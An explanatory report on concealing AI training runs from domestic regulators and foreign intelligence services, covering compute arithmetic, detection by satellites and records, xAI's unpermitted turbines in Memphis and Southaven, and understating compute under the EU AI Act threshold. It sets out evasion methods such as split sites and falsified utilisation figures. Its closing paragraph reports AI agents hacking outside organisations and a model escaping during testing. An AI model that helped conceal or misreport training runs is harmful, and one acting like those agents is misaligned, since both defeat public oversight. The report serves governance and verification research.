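# Concealing AI development from a domestic regulator and from foreign intelligence services

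## Two kinds of concealment and what each watcher can see

Concealing AI development means hiding the training of an AI model, or important facts about it, from people who would limit it or prepare against it if they knew. Developers make a model by training it, which involves running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to process a large body of data and adjust the model's internal numbers. This takes buildings, electricity and hardware that only a few manufacturers can make. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) bases a case for regulation on these physical requirements. It argues that an authority can detect computing hardware, measure it and deny people access to it, whereas data and algorithms are intangible and easy to share.

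How far this holds for a developer who is trying to hide depends a good deal on who is looking. A domestic regulator is a local, national or EU authority with legal power over the developer. A foreign intelligence service collects information on another state's activities but has no legal power over them.

Larkfield is an invented company in a country that requires developers to report any training run above a set size, as some real laws do. Its managers want to escape a safety review that would delay their next model by six months. They put the chips in a leased industrial building, record them in the accounts as film-rendering equipment, and report nothing. The regulator doesn't know the run exists. But the planning office has the building's drawings, the utility measures its power use, the customs office has the import papers, and the regulator could question any of the two hundred people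 who work on the project.

A covert project is one that a state hides from other states. For example, a government might promise a rival not to train any model above a certain size, then train one anyway. It could put the chips in a hall on a military base and run them from the base's own power plant. Much the same paperwork exists, but the government holds it, and an employee who talks to the rival commits a crime. The rival has to rely on satellite images, chip sales, intercepted messages and any informants it can find.

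Both examples are cases of total concealment, which means hiding the existence of a training run or of the computers that carry it out. Larkfield could instead have reported the run and halved the figure for its size. That would be misreporting, which means admitting that a system or run exists while giving false or incomplete figures for its compute, capabilities or incidents. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) make nearly the same distinction for agreements between states. A verifier has to check that declared uses of AI chips are what the developer claims, and separately that no undeclared uses exist. They point out that undeclared work can take place in a hidden data centre or in a known one whose operator does not account for all of its use. So Larkfield may not need a secret building. It could train the model in a known data centre and describe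 the work as something else. A satellite image of the site would then be almost no help to the regulator, who would need access to logs, code and staff.

### The size of what a developer has to hide

The usual measure of a training run is its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that the chips perform. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, roughly one addition or multiplication. Four quantities determine the total:

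training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

A chip's peak speed is the most operations it could perform in a second. Its utilisation is the share of that peak it achieves in practice, which is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Nvidia's H100, which many developers have used for training, peaks at about 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s perform 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations per second, so a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

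*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW. A developer can reduce this to about 13 MW by using 10,000 chips, but the same training run then takes 290 days. That delay is a serious drawback because frontier language models are scaling quickly. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, finds that their training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest runs would be about 3.6 times larger by the time the slow run finished.

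A frontier training run, one near the largest scale of its time, now uses well over 10^26 FLOP. As of September 2026, the largest run Epoch AI lists is for xAI's model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. On the assumptions above, it would occupy 100,000 H100s for nearly five months. This is only the largest known run, and newer ones may well be larger. *My picture of the present in AI*, on the forum LessWrong, estimates about 10^27 FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, assuming 300 MW of power, 200,000 H100s or the equivalent, 40% utilisation and three months of training. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, on the same forum, gives a similar figure of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for what is "probably Mythos 5". Both are unofficial estimates based on assumed inputs, not disclosures.

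The Mythos calculation uses a peak speed of 2 × 10^15 for the H100, twice the figure above, because the chip works faster when it stores numbers in 8 bits instead of 16. An outsider who had counted every chip in the building would still be wrong by a factor of two if he guessed the number format wrongly, and by more if he did not know how long the run had lasted. A developer could misreport its compute by that much without an outsider detecting it from the chip count alone.

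Analysts compare sites with different chips by converting each site's computing capacity into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same capacity. The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knows of, Amazon and Anthropic's site at New Carlisle, has the capacity of roughly 700,000 H100s and about 1.1 GW of power. Our 10^26 FLOP run would use a seventh of that computing capacity for a month. A company that already operates at this scale could probably hide a run most easily inside its own declared business.

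Someone who does need a secret site can also split it into several smaller ones. Scher and Thiergart describe 20 data centres of 5,000 H100s each that train one model together over long-distance links. Each would draw about 6 MW, as much as some 5,500 American homes, which they think is too little to reveal a secret data centre. They expect this approach to become workable for large training runs, and for illustration they assume it would cost 30% more than a single site. A company might be unwilling to pay the extra, but a state that had decided to break an agreement probably would.

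### Who has which evidence

Very little of the evidence is open to both watchers on the same terms.

| Evidence | What it can show | Domestic regulator | Foreign intelligence service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and environmental permits | Floor area, generators, cooling | The builder files them, often with a local office; a national authority may have to ask for them | Reads what the other state publishes |
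| Utility records | A large and steady electrical load | Can order the utility to hand them over, where the law allows | Needs the utility's cooperation, a hacked network or a recruited employee |
| Tax records | Hardware purchases, rents, wages | The tax office has them; secrecy rules may keep them from other agencies | Depends on a leak or a theft |
| Customs records | Imports of chips | The customs office has them; smuggled chips leave false records or none | Has its own country's export records and any that allies share |
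| Inspections | Chips, logs, cabling | Enters under a statutory power or a warrant | Enters only if the other state consents, normally under an agreement |
| Compelled testimony | Purpose, size and ownership of a run | Can summon staff and penalise lies, if it has that power | Cannot compel anyone; can talk to the willing |
| Satellite images | Buildings, cooling and power equipment | Buys them from commercial providers | Buys them or takes its own, without permission |
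| Trade data | Who bought which chips, and how many | Can demand sales records from sellers under its authority | Collects commercial data; asks manufacturers at home and in allied states |
| Intercepts | Plans, names, places | Seldom has the power; police or a security service may, with a warrant | Collects them abroad as routine work; careful targets encrypt or stay offline |
| Informants | Whatever an insider knows | Can protect and reward whistleblowers | Recruits in secret, among people whom their own state can jail |

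How much a regulator can see depends on its legal powers and how they are divided. Without a power of entry or a right to demand records, it can see little more than a journalist can. Where those powers exist, they are often split among several offices that do not share information. Intelligence services are not limited by the target country's laws, but they have to find other ways to get almost everything a regulator could simply ask for.

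Satellite images come closest to being a source that both the domestic regulator and foreign intelligence services can use. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, analysts can pick out data halls, substations, rows of backup generators and cooling towers at a resolution of 50 centimetres, and commercial images start at around $15 per square kilometre. The roof hides the chips, so analysts usually have to recognise a site by its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, describe how this clue fades as sites shrink. A facility of 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 MW of heat and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, though the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. That looks odd from above, since only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500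 square metres have a cooling tower. A site of 1,000 H100-equivalents needs only air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and a site of 100 fits in a shipping container.

Koopmanschap and Barten's evidence for where satellites fail comes largely from one experiment. The researcher Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images, and it found every facility above 10 MW in the sample but missed all four below. Four misses are not many, and the estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide. If an owner is trying to hide, Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out secret sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider the larger size difficult to conceal. Intelligence agencies may do better than open research, but the public cannot know by how much.

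Chip sales can reveal who owns AI chips without revealing where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, while its catalogue of large data centres gives the locations of only 15%. They expect that further work could trace much of the remainder and would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for, which sets a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster.

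An inspector who can enter a building can usually tell quickly whether it is a data centre. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that server racks and their cooling are unmistakable from inside. The same proposal considers sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter, because a smelter has power lines large enough for a large data centre and could secretly be converted into one.

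### Detection, identification and proof

Detection means noticing evidence of a hidden activity. Identifying who runs it and what it is for is a separate and often harder task. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, a directory entry updated in September 2026, illustrates this with a Nebraska data centre that nobody is hiding. Epoch AI estimates that the site has 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 MW of power, based on satellite images, regulatory filings, chip data and a model that infers power from cooling equipment. It names Google as the owner, but marks the user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative". 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as saying that even after a perfect analysis of a site, "we may still be in the dark about who uses it".

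Each watcher must also prove what it has found, and to a different audience. A regulator has to satisfy a court or an appeal body with lawfully obtained documents. A government that accuses another has to persuade allies, and perhaps its own public, with material that it may not want to show, since the target of a published intercept learns which line to stop using. Baker and colleagues say that one weakness of national intelligence as a means of verification is that third parties find it harder to check.

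Weak evidence also produces false alarms, and a small calculation shows how many. Suppose that a test, perhaps a program like Clymer's, catches 90% of covert sites and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Someone applies it to 500 data centres of which exactly one is covert. (The number is realistic for a search among large sites: Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide above 10 MW.) The test wrongly flags 5% of 499 sites, which is about 25, and it flags the covert one nine times in ten. That makes about 26 flags, and the chance that any one of them is right is

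0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 24.95) ≈ 3.5%

The test is a fairly good one. The result is poor because ordinary sites outnumber the covert one so heavily.

This hardly matters for a regulator with a right of entry, because it can visit all 26 sites. It will find the covert one unless the test missed it, which happens 10% of the time. A foreign service usually cannot visit any of them, so it needs a second kind of evidence. If a second test has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first, a site flagged by both tests has about a 39% chance of being the covert one, up from 3.5%. However, the chance of missing the covert site also rises, from 10% to 19%. Independence is also a generous assumption, because an owner who hides the cooling will probably have thought about the power lines too.

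Smaller sites make detection harder for both the regulator and foreign intelligence services. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW, about the power that 100 H100s draw. Applying the same test to 10,000 of them would produce about 500 flags, each with less than a 0.2% chance of being correct. A regulator may not have enough inspectors to check them all.

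### From seeing a run to stopping it

To stop a hidden run, an authority must see it, recognise it for what it is and act, so the chance of stopping it is the product of the chances of those three steps. An authority that sees nine runs in ten, recognises eight in ten of those it sees and acts on two in ten of those it recognises stops about one run in seven. Perfect detection would raise that only to about one in six, so better satellites are not always the remedy.

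Regulatory capacity is the staff, skills, money and legal powers that an authority has for finding and checking facts. It mostly affects seeing and recognising. For example, a planning officer may look at drawings for 130 MW of cooling without knowing what they imply. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's interests distort the decisions of the authority that oversees it. Willingness is an authority's readiness to look for a violation and act on what it finds. Capture can reduce willingness, but an honest official may also hold back because the town needs the jobs or because the government fears falling behind a rival.

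State sponsorship means that a government actively helps to carry out and hide a project, rather than merely tolerating it. This can weaken all three links at once, because the government can keep permits secret, prosecute informants and supply power that no utility measures. Scher and Thiergart note that the United States has at least 100 naval reactors, each producing tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity, so the larger ones could each run 100,000 H100s. They also expect companies to be less capable of deception than states and more likely to have whistleblowers.

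The two watchers also differ in how they can respond. A regulator with the right powers can fine Larkfield or order it to switch off the chips, and the courts and police can enforce the order. A government that discovers a rival's covert project can't send police to shut it down. It can protest, impose sanctions, start its own project, or resort to sabotage or force, and it may decide that each of these would harm it more than the hidden run does.

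## xAI's gas turbines in Memphis: what a local regulator saw and did

Elon Musk's company xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, built its Colossus data centre in South Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024. The site was always public knowledge. *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*, a timeline by the Southern Environmental Law Center, the legal nonprofit that represents the company's opponents, records that the local chamber of commerce announced the "world's largest supercomputer" at a press conference on 5 June 2024. The disputes of the next two years were about how many gas turbines the site had for power, how many were running, and whether they needed permits.

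Work had begun only that spring, and Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, reports that the site went live in July. Its grid allocation was 8 MW at first and rose to 150 MW in November. 8 MW would run about 6,000 H100s, based on Scher and Thiergart's estimate of power per chip. xAI generated the rest of the power it needed with natural gas turbines.

The federal Clean Air Act requires an air permit before anyone builds or operates a major source of pollution. In Memphis the Shelby County Health Department issues these permits. Residents noticed the turbines first, and on 1 August 2024 the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC) asked the department for any permits covering the site. The department found none. On 26 August SELC wrote to the county's health officer on behalf of four local groups and asked her to investigate, in a letter headed *xAI's Turbines Likely Require Air Permits*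 (2024). Data Center Dynamics reported that the groups put the number of turbines at 18 at that point.

xAI's position was that temporary units needed no permit. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes the company's side as saying in a webinar that temporary sources could stay in place "for up to 364 days a year" without one. The Health Department took a similar view early on, as The Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* reported. So within three months of the announcement the regulator knew that there were turbines on the site and that they had no permits. It had detected the activity and concluded that the law did not require it to do anything.

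### Counting the turbines

In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit to run 15 turbines around the clock. On 9 April the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC) and its allies gave the Health Department aerial photographs that showed 35. SouthWings, a group of volunteer pilots, helped them get the pictures. SELC's *New images reveal Elon Musk's xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number* puts the turbines' combined capacity at 422 MW, almost the same as a public gas power plant in nearby Brownsville. SELC argued that the emissions from so many turbines legally made the site a major source.

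Some days later the mayor of Memphis, Paul Young, said only 15 of the 35 turbines were running. SELC and SouthWings went back with a thermal camera, which picks up the heat of a working turbine. On 24 April SELC reported that more than 30 were running. Willison cites a Guardian count of 33.

SELC was a party to the dispute, but there is good reason to accept its count. Anyone could check the photographs, and xAI's reported argument in the webinar was about whether the 35 turbines needed permits, not their number. The evidence on use is a little weaker because a thermal image covers only one moment. It can't show how many hours a turbine has run, and xAI could in principle have started more turbines between the mayor's statement and the flight.

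It is unclear whether the Health Department had its own count of the turbines by then, though an inspector could have made one by walking round the site. The mayor could have asked the company for the number, but the figure the mayor gave the public was less reliable than photographs taken from a small aircraft.

The difference would also have mattered to anyone estimating the site's computing capacity. If the turbines were all the same size, 15 would supply about 180 MW, enough for roughly 140,000 H100s on the same estimate, and all 35 could supply enough for about 325,000. Both figures are rough, because an operator keeps some turbines spare and the grid also supplied power. Still, an analyst who relied on the mayor would have been off by a factor of two. The dispute was never about a hidden training run, and photographs of the turbines could not have revealed one, because they don't show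 what the chips were doing.

### The permit and the appeal

Hundreds of people attended the county's hearing on the permit on 25 April 2025, and according to SELC every commenter opposed it. On 17 June SELC gave notice that the NAACP, a national civil rights organisation, intended to sue. The Health Department approved the permit for 15 turbines on 2 July. Ars Technica's *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines* reported that imaging showed 24 on the site at the time. The permit required xAI to keep operating records. Until then, residents had relied on occasional thermal images.

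xAI did remove the other 20 turbines, though accounts differ on when and why. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Removes Gas Turbines From Memphis Data Center After Public Outcry* reported removals in May, SELC links them to its notice in June, and a statement from the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee, *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities*, places them after the permit. The 24 turbines still there in July suggest that xAI removed them in stages, in which case no single step by the regulator or the campaigners explains it.

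The NAACP and the local group Young, Gifted & Green appealed to the Memphis and Shelby County Air Pollution Control Board on 16 July. They challenged the permit and the department's decision to let the earlier turbines run without one. The board heard arguments for seven hours on 15 December. Several members expressed serious concerns about the department's decisions, but the board dismissed the appeals as moot, meaning there was no longer a live dispute to settle. It therefore never ruled on whether the turbines had been legal in 2024.

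More than ten months passed between SELC's first letter and the permit. A developer in xAI's position could complete several large training runs in that time without needing to hide anything, provided the regulator let it operate while deciding about the power supply.

### The federal agency's answer

In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency addressed the legal question in a new rule on turbine emissions, stating that it had historically regulated combustion turbines as stationary sources, "even those that may be portable" (EPA, 2026). The 364-day argument resembles an existing exemption for piston engines that stay in one place for up to 12 months, but those engines must meet separate emission standards. Portable turbines have no such standards, so the agency warned that exempting them too could leave them without any emission limits.

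Instead, it created a temporary category with less testing and paperwork, in which a small or medium-sized turbine may stay for up to 24 months. If the turbine stays longer, it loses that status retroactively, and the owner is liable for any breach of the ordinary standards from the first day. Replacing it with another temporary turbine, or moving it to another part of the site, does not restart the 24 months.

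SELC took the rule as confirmation that the turbines had always needed permits. That seems a fair reading of the agency's past practice, but the policy may change. The law firm Clark Hill's *EPA's New Turbine Rules Provide Air Permitting Relief for Data Centers* (2026) explains that the rule will also exclude portable turbines if the agency adopts emission standards for them as mobile engines. They would then fall outside the permit system. According to *'Mobile' Sources For On-Site Generation May Be A Risky Bet* (Collins and Boudreau, 2026), the agency's air chief confirmed on 31 March that it was considering such a policy for large generators at data centres.

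### Southaven: the regulator knew and the neighbours did not

By then xAI had repeated the arrangement across the state line. On 16 July 2025, the day of the Memphis appeal, its affiliate MZX Tech bought a former power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, to supply a second data centre, Colossus 2. DeSoto County News reports that the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality told xAI in writing that month that it could treat the turbines as "mobile" because each would stay on a flatbed trailer. The turbines arrived between August and December, according to the NAACP's later complaint. SELC says the first public sign of them came in November, when neighbours began to complain of noise, about four months after the state regulator knew of the plan.

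The January rule changed little in practice. Nearly two weeks after it came out, reporters flew a thermal drone over the site. Floodlight's resulting story, *Thermal Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations*, says that more than a dozen of the 27 turbines were running without permits. Bruce Buckheit, a former head of air enforcement at the federal agency, said this violated the law. Mississippi's regulators maintained that turbines on trailers needed no permit, xAI did not comment, and the federal agency deferred to the local authorities.

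xAI had meanwhile applied to build a permanent plant of 41 turbines in Southaven. Nobody spoke in its favour at a three-hour hearing on 17 February 2026, according to SELC, and the state approved it three weeks later. A spokesperson for the regulator told HNGN, in *Elon Musk's AI Company xAI to Build Power Plant in Southaven* (2026), that the draft permit "met all legal and technical requirements". It covered the future plant and not the temporary turbines that were already running.

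In July, journalists used a records request to obtain emails between the state regulator and xAI's consultants. According to Reuters' *Pollution from Musk's unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities*, the emails showed 59 turbines without federal permits, 57 of them in Southaven. The company had publicly acknowledged 27. That figure dated from January, so part of the gap may be turbines that arrived later; SELC says six came in March. But the regulator had the current number in its correspondence while the public had a figure less than half as large. By October the count in the lawsuit had reached 69.

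Outsiders had to show Memphis officials what was on the site, but officials in Southaven already knew what was on the site there. Outsiders used American public-records law to get the number of turbines from them, and a foreign intelligence service could have read that number in the newspaper.

### The lawsuit

The NAACP sued xAI and MZX Tech in federal court on 14 April 2026. It alleged that they had built and run at least 27 turbines, with a combined capacity of at least 495 MW, without the required permits. It sought penalties of up to $124,400 per day of violation, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI 'Colossus' Data Center* (2026). In May, it asked the court to shut the turbines down while the case continued.

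In June the Justice Department asked to join the case on the company's side and to have it dismissed. It argued that the data centre mattered to national security, because the armed forces use a version of Grok, and that only the federal government could decide whether to enforce the Act. Judge Debra Brown let the department join on 19 October but refused to dismiss the suit. Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026) quotes her finding that Congress intended to let private citizens sue even where federal and state governments decline to enforce the law.

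On 30 October she rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss. The company had argued that its turbines were mobile, that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue, and that citizen suits under the Act were unconstitutional. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* reports that she rejected all three arguments and found that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air-quality plan. The ruling is a serious setback for xAI's main defence, but the court has not found the company liable, imposed a penalty or ruled on the request to shut the turbines down.

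The state regulator still maintains that the temporary turbines comply with state rules, and it has allowed some of them to run for five months beyond their original 12 because the permanent ones are late. In November, after two days of testimony, it upheld its own permit for the permanent plant, as The Daily Memphian's *Mississippi regulator affirms SpaceXAI turbine permits* reports. xAI, which is now part of Musk's SpaceX and called SpaceXAI, said in August that it would replace the unpermitted turbines with a permitted plant. This could take at least a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*.

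### Why the regulators held back

Memphis and Southaven both had money at stake. xAI has announced a $20 billion investment in Southaven, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*. In August 2025 the Memphis City Council set aside a quarter of the tax revenue from xAI for the neighbourhoods closest to its sites. Patrick Anderson, an SELC attorney, said Mississippi's regulators seemed more interested in speeding the project along than in reviewing its effects.

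The evidence that economic interest slowed the regulators is circumstantial. No published document shows an official delaying a decision to protect jobs or tax revenue, and each agency read the law in a way that, if correct, left it nothing to enforce. An honestly mistaken regulator would have behaved much like an unwilling one through most of 2024 and 2025. Mississippi's conduct after January 2026 is stronger evidence, because the state carried on as before even though the federal agency had by then contradicted its reading in print. But the federal agency took no action either, though Senator Sheldon Whitehouse argued that the law obliged it to step in where the state would not. The regulators would probably have done much the same with better information, since they did not act even though their own emails mentioned 59 turbines.

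### Code names and non-disclosure agreements

xAI at least announced Colossus under its own name. Many developers of American data centres stay anonymous until they have secured the land and the tax terms. An agent approaches the local economic development office and asks officials to sign a non-disclosure agreement, often before naming the client. The project then appears in council papers under a code name, and a newly formed company with an unfamiliar name files the applications. Developers have ordinary commercial reasons for this, since landowners raise their prices for a rich buyer and competitors watch where rivals build. The effect, though, is that officials who have signed cannot tell their colleagues or the public what they know, and the others may vote on a project without knowing who will use it.

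Elizabeth Dwoskin reported in the Washington Post in 2019 that Midlothian, Texas, had approved more than $10 million in tax breaks for a data centre whose developer called itself Sharka LLC. Two months after the approval, the city revealed that Sharka was Google. The head of the local development agency had known this during the negotiations, but the company had demanded secrecy.

Memphis had a milder version of the same problem. SELC describes months of closed-door negotiations between xAI and local officials before the announcement, and says in a May 2025 press release that the process surprised some local leaders. In Southaven, MZX Tech bought the land, so a resident who searched the property records for "xAI" might have found nothing.

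Such arrangements hide a site's owner and purpose much better than its size. An applicant using a code name normally still has to give the planning office a floor plan and the fire department a list of generators, but the officials who hold those papers may not know which developer they relate to. A legal order to produce the papers would normally override a non-disclosure agreement, but a national AI regulator would first have to work out which of some 3,000 American counties to ask.

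## The EU AI Act's compute threshold: misreporting a training run

A regulator that can't find every data centre can instead require developers to report their own training runs. The European Union does this through its 2024 AI Act, whose obligations for developers of general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2025. These models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, can perform a wide range of tasks. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough that they could do serious harm across the EU. Their developers must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

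The law presumes that a model belongs in the stricter group if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of crossing that threshold or of learning that it will. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) point out that developers allocate their chips before a large run begins, so they should estimate the total compute before starting and notify then if the estimate exceeds the threshold. A developer that expects to stay below it must keep checking during the run. The notification gives the compute to two significant figures and explains how it was estimated. If a developer fails to notify, the Commission can put the model in the stricter group itself and fine the company.

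A company above the threshold may argue that its model is not among the most advanced and should be exempt. It has to supply the evidence, and the Commission won't accept safety measures as a reason. If the Commission later learns that the company's information was wrong, it can withdraw the exemption.

The duties fall on any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. The Commission therefore has legal power over OpenAI in California and DeepSeek in China, although most of the chips, staff and records it might want to examine are outside the EU. Its main leverage is the power to fine these companies or keep their models off the EU market.

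### What counts towards the total

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, notes that no agreed standard exists for measuring training compute. Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of data. The EU uses a cumulative total that also includes later fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. For example, if a developer generates 100 private training samples and keeps the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts.

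Developers don't have to count the compute used for tests of the finished model, experiments whose results they threw away, or the training of auxiliary models that score the main model's answers. They can also leave out the training of a larger "parent" model whose abilities they pass on to a smaller one through distillation. A small model could therefore get much of its ability from a very large run and still be legally below the threshold.

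The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. But the Commission has announced it will base its enforcement on them, so they are the best guide to what it would treat as misreporting.

The Commission's guidelines let developers estimate compute from their hardware, using the formula from the first section. To check such an estimate, the Commission would need to verify each input to the formula and which training phases the developer counted.

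| Input | Where the Commission could check it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Purchase orders, rental contracts, invoices | The same chips may do several jobs at once |
| Running time | Billing records, the cluster's job logs | Runs stop and restart |
| Peak speed | The chip maker's specifications | Depends on the number format used in training |
| Utilisation | The developer's own measurements | Outsiders seldom have a record of it |
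| Phases included | A full list of jobs, interviews with staff | The developer decides which jobs belong to which model |

Under the guidelines, every operation counts equally, whatever its number format. A developer that trained in 8-bit format but used the chip's lower 16-bit peak speed in its calculation would therefore report half the true total, unless it also adjusted the utilisation figure.

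### Reporting 30% instead of 40%

Suppose that Larkfield, the invented company from the first section, wants to sell its next model in Europe. It rents 10,000 H100s and trains on them for 3 million seconds, or about 35 days, at 40% utilisation:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3,000,000 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

That is above the threshold. Larkfield's managers write down 30% instead of 40%, which lowers the total to 0.9 × 10^25. This is below the threshold, so they send no notification and keep the false estimate in their files in case the Commission asks.

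If it does ask, it will be able to verify nearly everything. The supplier's invoices confirm the chip count and the rental period, and Nvidia publishes the peak speed. A utilisation of 30% isn't suspicious, because utilisation varies a good deal with the model's design and the network between the chips.

The Commission's best check is to calculate the total another way. For many large language models, the guidelines give the approximation

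training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable internal numbers, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. If Larkfield's model has 200 billion parameters and learned from 10 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.2 × 10^25, which contradicts the company's estimate. To match that estimate, Larkfield would also have to claim that it used only 7.5 trillion tokens. Its data records, its training logs and the summary of training content that every developer must publish would then have to agree with that claim. Larkfield could lie about the number of parameters instead, but anyone with access to the model can count them.

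The error margin makes it harder to build a case against Larkfield. A developer may use any estimation method if, in its best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The true total of 1.2 × 10^25 is 33% above the reported 0.9 × 10^25, just outside the margin. If Larkfield had reported 0.93 × 10^25, the error would have been 29%, which is within it. A run of almost 1.3 × 10^25 could be acceptably estimated at just below the threshold.

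The margin is meant for honest uncertainty, so a company that measured 40% can't claim that 30% was its best judgement. But the Commission would have to show that the company knew the true figure. The decisive evidence would probably be an internal message or an employee's account, since the calculation alone might look like an honest error.

Larkfield could get the same result by leaving out a phase. If pre-training took 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP and the later phases took 0.3 × 10^25, it could report only the first number. This might not be a lie, since a company that followed the usual practice of counting only the final pre-training run would reach the same figure in good faith.

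### Who gains from a false figure

Only a developer close to the threshold can escape the stricter duties in this way. Reporting 30% utilisation instead of 40% works for runs between 1.0 and about 1.33 × 10^25 FLOP. Grok 4 used an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 50 times the threshold. To get below the threshold by changing the utilisation alone, xAI would have had to report less than 0.8%, and no regulator would believe that a company had left more than 99% of its chips' capacity unused.

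A developer in the right range would soon outgrow it if it kept up with the frontier. If its training compute grew fivefold a year, its runs would go from 1.0 to 1.33 × 10^25 FLOP in about nine weeks, so misreporting would probably work for only one model.

A few companies above that range might also benefit from underreporting. When a developer asks for an exemption, the Commission considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. A company that used 3 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore improve its chances by reporting 2 × 10^25, but it would also need to explain the model's test results.

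The Commission can also put a model that falls below the threshold in the stricter group because of its capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientific experts. This limits what Larkfield can gain from misreporting, but strong test results wouldn't prove that its compute figure was false. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that algorithms for language models improve enough every nine months to match a doubling of compute. On that estimate, a third more compute is equivalent to less than four months of progress in algorithms, so Larkfield's model would look like the work of slightly better engineers.

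The public danger from this kind of misreporting is probably small for now, since a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP uses about one-fortieth as much compute as Grok 4's. Developers of the largest models can't escape the rules by adjusting their compute. They have more to gain from false statements about what their models can do, which a later section covers.

### The Commission's powers and its first requests

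The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order a company to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, which may well include some developers near the threshold. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the same maximum applies to ignoring a request for information or answering it misleadingly. So if Larkfield lies in its reply, it can be fined for the reply as well as for the missing notification.

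The Commission's powers beyond requesting documents are less clear. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the Commission reserves the right to interview company staff during investigations. Mondaq describes powers to interview people and inspect premises, but ties them to AI systems, the products that companies build on top of models. For the models themselves, it lists requests for information, evaluations and corrective measures. An evaluation would do little to expose a false compute figure, because testing a finished model doesn't reveal how many tokens it was trained on.

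The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, while Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. One set covered security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor their models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks. Neither set is known to have covered training compute.

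It is also unclear whether the requests were legally binding. Mondaq says they were, but Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". For AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request but can be fined for giving a misleading answer. For models, Mondaq says a company can also be fined for ignoring a request, so the title may not mean that companies were free to decline.

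In October the Commission's vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. The Commission was asking about incidents that summer in which their models had hacked outside organisations. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before they became public. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing.

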